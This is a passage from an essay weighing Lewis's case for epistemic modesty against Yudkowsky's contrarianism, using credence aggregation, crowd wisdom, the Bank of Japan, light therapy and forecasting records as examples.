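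But multiplying would be a mistake for Adam and Beatrice as Lewis describes them, because they have seen the same leaves and would count them twice. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, show that the right method also depends on what the credences are about. Suppose two people who know nothing about a coin's bias each toss it 20 times in private. If they exchange their full opinions about the bias, multiplying gives exactly what they would believe after seeing all 40 tosses. If they exchange only their credences that the next toss will be heads, the right answer is close to the average. For example, if each saw 15 heads, each would have a credence of 0.73. All 40 tosses would justify 0.74, but multiplying the odds gives 0.88.

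The starting odds matter too. Suppose Adam and Beatrice saw independent evidence, but both knew beforehand that only a tenth of the trees in the wood are oaks. Then even Beatrice's 0.4 means she saw evidence that pointed strongly to an oak. Pettigrew and Weisberg correct for this by dividing out the starting odds, which gives 24 to 1, or 96%.

So the same two numbers can justify 0.6, 0.73 or 0.96. Lewis's promise is reasonable for people who have talked through all their evidence. But he says that peers should also meet in the middle when they have only heard each other's credences, which is when the middle is most likely to be wrong. His more basic claim still holds, because none of these rules gives Adam's credence extra weight for being Adam's.

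### From one peer to a whole field

Lewis expects the gains to grow with the number of people. If people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their guesses are independent and centred on the truth, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guessers. With ten people it is about a third of one person's typical error, and with a hundred it is a tenth.

Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. If b is the size of the shared error and s is the typical size of the individual ones, the average of n guesses has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n. Adding guessers shrinks only the second term. In *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, Alexander describes asking his readers for the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km. Individuals were off by 918 km on average, pairs by 714 km and crowds of a hundred by 243 km. The square-root rule would predict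 about 92 km for the hundred. Alexander can't tell whether a shared error, such as everyone picturing the same distorted map, would stop larger crowds from improving. In a bigger study he describes, of guesses at a Dutch casino, the crowd's error did seem to approach zero.

Economists read the same textbooks and the same studies, so agreement among a thousand of them is probably much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent guessers. That is a reason to be less confident in their consensus, but not to prefer your own view, unless you have somehow avoided the error they share.

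In any case, Lewis relies more on expertise than on numbers. He compares an amateur's brain to a sundial and the experts' to an atomic clock. Once you can read the clock, the sundial tells you almost nothing more about the time. His rule of thumb is to find the plausible experts on a question, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. (That last part may be too cautious. Pettigrew and Weisberg argue that a layperson can sometimes resolve a dispute between experts by multiplying. If two experts with independent evidence say 0.9 and 0.3, and everyone started from even odds, the layperson should say 0.79.)

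A few months of reading about a subject don't exempt you from deferring to its experts. In one poll, for example, 38 American economists were about evenly divided on whether the minimum wage costs low-skilled workers jobs. They all know the argument against it that someone who has just taken introductory economics may think is decisive.

Lewis asks people who, like Yudkowsky, explain why a field has gone wrong, "How are you better?" Showing that economists predict badly is no reason to trust yourself over them unless you predict better. If ideology distorts their work, it may distort yours too. Drug companies have bad incentives, but it is still easier to get good trial results for a drug that works, so their research may be more reliable than an intelligent amateur's reading. And even if you discredit professional philosophers, clever people outside universities may have thought about the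 question for longer than you have without reaching your conclusion.

If you have evidence that the experts haven't seen, Lewis suggests you predict how they would react to it, and then show it to them. He credits Pablo Stafforini, another effective altruist, with a way to do this. A contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's argument. The sceptic pays the fee if the argument persuades the expert, and the contrarian pays if it doesn't.

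### Lewis's own credences

The researcher Carl Shulman suspected that Lewis would either reach absurd credences by applying strong modesty or quietly abandon it, and encouraged him to publish some of his credences. Lewis gave 10% to the existence of God and 10% to libertarian free will, which is incompatible with determinism. He gave 0.5% to the resurrection of Jesus, 1 in 100,000 to cold fusion ever having occurred, and 1 in a million to extrasensory perception.

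Under Rule M, Lewis's credence in God would have been something like 80%. He gets 10% by asking how reliable each group is, which Rule M forbids, so Yudkowsky's refutation of Rule M doesn't apply to him. He mostly discounts the world's believers because they didn't reach their belief independently. He also discounts the theism of most philosophers of religion, because believers are more likely to take up the subject. He gives heavy weight to the atheism of most intelligent and well-informed people, but he doesn't go below 10% because some very thoughtful people do believe.

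These credences aren't absurd, but Shulman's other suspicion is harder to dismiss, because someone just as modest could give philosophers of religion more weight and arrive at 30%. Lewis admits in a footnote that such adjustments leave plenty of room to fudge the answer.

### Choosing the experts

The same difficulty arises on factual questions. Suppose someone asked in the early 1940s whether explosives vastly more powerful than any then known would soon exist. Experts on explosives would generally have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know that the physicists were the right people to ask, you had to realise that the question was about atomic nuclei, which already required working out a good part of the physics.

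Lewis grants that this begins to look like an inside view. He suggests checking whether experts of one kind changed their minds after talking to the other, or whether a third party with access to both took a side, as the American and German governments did. But the governments kept their work secret, so an ordinary person could hardly have used that clue. Lewis also suggests working out for yourself which considerations bear on a question and deferring only on how much each one matters. Astronomers who dismissed space travel agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it needed, but they were wrong about whether anyone could produce it, which was outside their field. This advice is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky. If even this approach fails, Lewis thinks you should give up on a confident opinion.

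A later critic on the Forum imagines that you have picked Geoff and Hilda as equally reliable experts on sleeping pills, and that Geoff then defends his view with homeopathy. Surely you should now trust Geoff less, but on a strict reading of Lewis's rule you can't, because his argument is part of the disputed question. Lewis could reply that medical researchers reject homeopathy in general, so Geoff's argument is evidence about his reliability that doesn't depend on sleeping pills. That reply works for Geoff, but not for an expert whose mistake concerns only the question at hand.

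*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another Forum post, rejects the idea that you must treat opponents as equals until you can convince them. A commenter imagined "Anti-Richard", a double of the post's author, Richard, who knows all the same considerations but thinks that starting a nuclear war would be good in the very long run. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Richard over him. Richard answered that no procedure can settle this, and that you have to look at the claims and judge. The commenter pointed out that experience corrects some judgments, since people who thought it safe to jump off cliffs have died, but that nobody's views about the far future have been corrected in this way.

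Lewis accepts part of Richard's answer, since he says nobody can build an outside view without some initial judgements of their own. The commenter still seems right that those judgements deserve more trust on questions where feedback from the world could have corrected them.

### Applying modesty to itself

Lewis says that most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, reject views like his. *More hope for conciliationism* cites more than a dozen papers on objections to such views. So a modest person should apparently defer to the epistemologists and reject modesty.

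Elga defends the equal weight view, but in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010) he argues that any version without exceptions fails because it gives incoherent advice when people disagree about how to handle disagreement. Suppose Adam gives peers equal weight and Beatrice ignores them. Under his view, Adam should move his credence about the tree from 0.8 to 0.6. But if Beatrice is also his peer on how to handle disagreement, he should move halfway towards her method, which would have left him at 0.8. That gives 0.7, and he can't hold both credences.

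Elga would therefore revise his views in response to disagreement on other subjects, but not on disagreement itself. He compares this to a consumer magazine that rates itself the best consumer magazine every year. The editors can't stand by their ratings of toasters while recommending a rival that contradicts them, though a reader might call their rating of themselves special pleading. Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that neither this defence nor another by the philosopher Pittard succeeds.

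Lewis makes the same exemption and admits that it is inelegant. He suggests that his opponents may be defending a right to keep their beliefs, rather than claiming that doing so makes them more accurate. He adds that milder views have a similar problem. If you give peers only some weight, and most of them give peers less, you should give them less too, and then reconsider under your new rule. You can avoid this by ignoring peers altogether, but then you wouldn't reconsider your belief that the bins go out on Thursday even if all your neighbours had put theirs out on Tuesday.

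An inconsistency about disagreement seems a poor reason to ignore economists about the minimum wage. But Lewis trusts his own reasoning over that of most specialists on a question they have studied for years, and he has little answer to "How are you better?"

### When everyone defers

Modest people can also mislead one another. Suppose Beatrice takes Lewis's advice and moves to 0.6, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, another peer, looks at the tree and thinks 0.4. The average of the three impressions is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.53. But Charlie hears 0.6 from Beatrice, so he gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3, or 0.6, which counts Adam's impression one and a half times. In a large group, people could end up deferring to a consensus that few of them would have reached on their own.

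Lewis's remedy is for people to publish their impressions and label them as impressions. This would work if people did it, but hardly anyone does outside a few small communities, and experts don't normally say how much of their opinion comes from other experts.

A commenter on the Forum simulated a milder version of the problem, in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each guess is a weighted average of what the person sees and the crowd's average so far. The more people deferred to the crowd, the more slowly its average approached the true weight. But individual guesses were usually most accurate when everyone gave the crowd's average a weighting of about 78%, even though this much deference slowed the group down.

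Lewis argues that even complete deference to experts need not stop people from examining the evidence and finding the experts' mistakes, because they can work on an idea without believing it. A researcher can build the best case against the consensus, think it will probably fail, and still find the work worthwhile because one of many such attempts may succeed. Lewis cites the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own views on monetary policy but says that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. Lewis concedes that few people may be able to spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail, and that the best scientists may have to be overconfident. He thinks the community should limit the damage from this overconfidence rather than celebrate it.

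## Can anyone tell in advance when the experts are wrong?

In the comments under his essay, Lewis reduced Yudkowsky's position to the claims that experts fail fairly often on questions where a reasonable outsider could do better, and that an outsider can reliably identify those questions. If both are true, people can bet against a consensus and expect to win more often than they lose. If experts often fail but nobody can tell when, deferring to them is safer. Lewis expects experts to make mistakes, but he thinks recognising a mistake years later does little to show which experts to doubt now.

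### What broken institutions explain

Yudkowsky told his readers to expect three kinds of success. Hanson (2017), in *Why Be Contrarian?*, accepts that they can make original advances on rare occasions but doubts that they can often pick the right side when experts disagree. He thinks the book explains the third kind very well, which is how people can find better solutions for their own use. For example, officials who put up road signs often want to placate residents who dislike through traffic, so a driver with a map can sometimes find a better exit than the one on the sign.

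But the driver need not disagree with anyone, because the official may also know which exit is faster. Bad incentives explain why the sign doesn't help the driver, but not why two economists who have read the same studies disagree, or how a reader of their blogs could tell which of them is right. Hanson argues that to consistently pick the right one, the reader must be more meta-rational than the economists, not just more meta-rational than the general population.

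Hanson grants that Yudkowsky's study of probability and biases may be a sign of good judgement, but says Yudkowsky offers no evidence that it is, or that his advantage is large enough to justify his disagreements. Other signs, such as experience in the field, may count against him. Yudkowsky has pointed out that in many experiments about 10% of undergraduates don't show the bias being tested, and he expects that with practice he can match them. That sounds achievable, but the economists may be just as good as those undergraduates.

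Hanson does see one way broken institutions could help someone pick sides. If prestigious experts deny that their incentives are bad, and most people are afraid to contradict them, those who aren't afraid will be right more often. This is a reason to favour low-status experts over high-status ones, but Yudkowsky often does the reverse. Hanson's best guess is that Yudkowsky thinks he and his associates care more about the truth than other people do, though people on most sides of most disputes think the same about themselves.

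### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of picking a side is Japan's monetary policy. He believed Sumner and other economists who said the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and thought the mistake was costing the country trillions of dollars. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports in *Inadequate Equilibria* that inflation-adjusted GDP then grew by 2.3%, after a downward trend.

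Japan's Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on National Accounts for 2016* (2017) doesn't show a downward trend. Real GDP fell in fiscal 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, but grew by 3.2%, 0.5% and 0.8% in the next three years. It grew by 2.6% in fiscal 2013, which began in the same month as the new policy, and shrank by 0.3% the year after, when the government raised the consumption tax. One good year doesn't prove that the policy worked. Growth averaged 1.5% a year in the three years before the change and 1.2% in the four years after it, but this doesn't prove that the policy failed, because the earlier average includes a rebound from the crisis.

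Prices and spending fit Yudkowsky's account better. The GDP deflator, a broad measure of prices, fell every year from fiscal 2005 to 2012, held steady the next year, and then rose for two years. The tax accounts for some of that rise. GDP in current prices fell by 6% between fiscal 2005 and 2012 and rose by 9% over the next four years. But fast real growth did not return. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting (2026) puts real growth at about zero in fiscal 2023, 0.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025.

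The Japan Times (2024) reported a study by the Bank which estimated that, compared with what would have happened without the stimulus, GDP was as much as 1.8% higher on average between April 2013 and early 2024, and inflation as much as 0.7 percentage points higher. The newspaper noted that the Bank's research generally favours its own past policies. With GDP at about 530 trillion yen, 1.8% is about 9.5 trillion yen a year, or $87 billion at 110 yen to the dollar. At that rate, it would take more than twenty years to lose $2 trillion. Yudkowsky may still be right that the loss was in the trillions if a bolder policy would have achieved much more, but the results of the policy Japan tried don't show it.

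The Bank's wider review was lukewarm. *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024) reports the Bank's conclusion that the easing had not anchored inflation at 2% and that its huge purchases had distorted the bond market. Inflation did eventually pass the target, and the Bank of Japan (2025) forecast 2.7% for fiscal 2024. But this followed a worldwide jump in energy and food prices, so the policy can't explain much of the rise.

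A commenter under the book's opening chapter doubted that the Bank of Japan had done so badly before 2013. Japan's GDP per working-age adult had grown by 1.4% a year between 1992 and 2007, against 2.0% in the United States, and its unemployment had never exceeded 5.6%. Yudkowsky was probably right that looser money would help Japan, but he seems to have overestimated how much.

Lewis doesn't think the case would count against modesty even if Yudkowsky had been right about everything. A modest reader who couldn't follow the economics would also have preferred economists with good records to a central bank with a poor one, and Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, writing that governments hardly ever try an outsider's proposals, and that when they do, they pick the most conventional ones. That is a fair complaint, but it means his best-known example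 can't distinguish his method from Lewis's. Lewis wanted a case in which Yudkowsky had relied on his own knowledge of economics, with no authority on his side, and had turned out to be right.

### Light bulbs and feeding formula

The light bulbs are a better example of independent thinking. Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. An hour a day in front of a light box hadn't helped, but a stay in sunny Chile had, so Yudkowsky concluded that she needed more light. He found no published study of the idea but went ahead, spending about $600 on 130 LED bulbs for the living room and her bedroom. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly disappeared in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer bulbs. He said he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably, but thought other people with severe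 cases should try it if nothing else had helped.

Bright rooms were already the usual way to give light therapy in Sweden, according to *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008). The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to a light room or a three-week waiting list. Symptoms fell by at least half in 13 of the 24 people they assessed after the light room, and in none of the 24 on the waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so expectation may explain part of the difference. Patients visit these rooms rather than live in them, so Yudkowsky's version was still new in some respects, but medicine had neglected the idea less than he thought.

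A later trial tested something much closer to his version. *The Role of Water-Soluble Vitamins and Vitamin D*, a review of treatments for depression, reports that researchers assigned 62 people to either six hours a day in a very bright room at home or half an hour a day at a standard light box. Both groups improved by similar amounts. Everyone received some kind of light, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the light. Since the light box worked about as well as the bright room, most of these people were probably not like Yudkowsky's wife, so his suggestion about people whom light boxes have failed remains untested. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, plan to test another kind of room lighting, with parallel beams that look more like sunlight.

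But a person could buy the bulbs without believing that the doctors were wrong. Someone who gave the idea only a 10% chance of working should still have spent the $600 if a cure was worth more than $6,000 to them. Lewis also lets people trust their own experience of what works for them. He and Yudkowsky might have disagreed about how likely the lights were to work, but both could have tried them.

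Yudkowsky's other medical experiments had mixed results. He got rid of his dandruff with an imported antifungal shampoo, eight years after a dermatologist had diagnosed eczema. He also tried a meal-replacement drink he designed himself and a diet popular with economics bloggers, but neither gave him lasting control of his weight. He once feared that his girlfriend was having a stroke, but the emergency room staff weren't worried, and they were right, because she had a migraine. A commenter on the Forum pointed out that doctors often treat the most likely cause and expect patients to come back if the treatment fails. So Yudkowsky knew something about his dandruff that the dermatologist didn't, just as he knew that light boxes hadn't helped his wife and that Chile had. This kind of advantage is common and easy to recognise, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two economists to believe.

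In the case of infant feeding formula, Yudkowsky picked a side. Some newborns can't digest food and must be fed through a vein. The standard American formula got its fat from soybean oil, and doctors at Boston Children's Hospital thought Omegaven, a formula made with fish oil, was safer for the liver. In 2018, the year after the book appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Omegaven for children who already had liver problems from intravenous feeding. The approval relied on comparisons with earlier patients who had received soybean oil, and it didn't cover using Omegaven to prevent those problems. Yudkowsky's choice looks good, but he was again following specialists.

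### Whose record counts

A handful of cases can't settle how often contrarians are right. Lewis says that the people best known for correct contrarianism resemble venture capitalists, because their bold guesses are right more often than chance but still usually wrong. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5% of all claims against expert consensus are true, but 25% of one gifted contrarian's are. Other people should investigate her claims, since they are true five times as often as usual. But three out of four will still be false, so she should not be 90% confident in each one. Some contrarians with excellent records will also just have been lucky.

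Yudkowsky is open about his failures. He endorsed the science writer Gary Taubes's theory of obesity and later concluded that he had been badly wrong. He also lost money to a friend who expected faster AI progress than he did. In 2016 he bet against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and against Donald Trump winning the presidency, and lost both bets. The last two bets are weak evidence about contrarianism, because he was on the same side as a group of forecasters with outstanding records.

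One of Yudkowsky's defenders on the Forum wrote that he and his circle had "a really strong epistemic track record". Lewis thought the record was poor apart from one big success, on AI. He said that specialists who read the rationalists on God, free will or animal consciousness are usually unimpressed, even when they agree with the conclusions. The defender replied that new ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another, so people who import them early may be ahead of the specialists.

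The most concrete argument was about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, in which Yudkowsky had developed his own theory. A commenter recalled that the philosopher David Chalmers had sent Yudkowsky's paper to half a dozen leading decision theorists, none of whom were impressed. Lewis took reactions like these as a sign that the rationalists had gone wrong. They are some evidence of that, but only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that specialists are slow to accept good ideas. It is also hard to think of an experiment that would show which theory of rational choice is right.

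Shulman took a position between the two. He thought Yudkowsky had achieved some striking successes but overestimated how often institutions fail. He suggested that outsiders who find good arguments for one side of a dispute should read the experts on the other side and check whether they claim to know something the outsiders don't understand. He thought Yudkowsky had done this for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. The physicists who reject it make their arguments in public and don't claim to have other, more obscure ones. Shulman had not seen Yudkowsky take the same care with nutrition. This check can't guarantee that an outsider will pick the right side, but it would identify many people who have heard only one.

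### Yudkowsky on AI

The one big win that Lewis granted Yudkowsky was on AI. Yudkowsky was among the first people to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and many researchers came to take the danger seriously. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that this doesn't mean people should trust his estimate of how likely the catastrophe is. Yudkowsky had once predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build human-level AI before 2010. Later he was confident that AI would advance suddenly, in one place, and without much computing power, but the leading systems have needed enormous amounts of it.

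Garfinkel acknowledged in the post that he had cherry-picked these examples. He later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers, but he still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He also argued that being early does not show that someone is reliable, since people can reach a conclusion before everyone else by being too confident on too little evidence.

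An AI safety researcher replied that nobody does original work without making some bad predictions, and that people who avoid bold claims can't have a mixed record. The researcher added that records are hard to compare because some people mostly report their impressions and others their all-things-considered beliefs. Readers who defer only to people who sound well calibrated may end up following people who are themselves deferring to someone else. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but said this was a different question from how much weight to give his probabilities. He seems right. A good record of noticing neglected dangers is a reason to look into the next one Yudkowsky points out, but someone deciding how much to spend on it needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

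### What forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting tournaments provide the long records that these arguments lack. From 2011 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had thousands of volunteers give probabilities for world events, such as elections and wars, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. The top 2% in one year, whom the researchers called superforecasters, mostly stayed well ahead the next year, so they weren't just lucky. (They were the forecasters on Yudkowsky's side in 2016.) Their continued success supports his view that some people judge better than others. They could also tell from their scores that they were better, without having to trust their own opinion of their methods. But combined forecasts beat nearly all the individuals who contributed to them, which supports Lewis.

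Both results can hold at once. Suppose an ordinary forecaster's typical error is 20 points, a very good one's is 10, and their errors are independent. By the square-root rule, the average of a hundred ordinary forecasters has a typical error of 2 points, a fifth of the very good forecaster's. The most accurate weighted average gives her four times the weight of each ordinary forecaster. That is 57% of the total weight when she is combined with three ordinary forecasters, but only about 4% when she is combined with a hundred. So even someone who knows she is much better than average should mostly follow a large crowd, provided its members don't share an error.

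Sometimes people can. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists to predict the progress of AI. The superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, by 2025. The specialists gave about 9%. AI systems did it in July 2025. In late 2021, Yudkowsky had put the chance of AI having this ability by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who was debating with him how suddenly AI would advance, had said 8%. All of them thought it would probably not happen, and a single question is weak evidence about anyone's judgement. But Yudkowsky came closer than the superforecasters, who have some of the best forecasting records in the world, on a subject he had studied for much longer than most of them.
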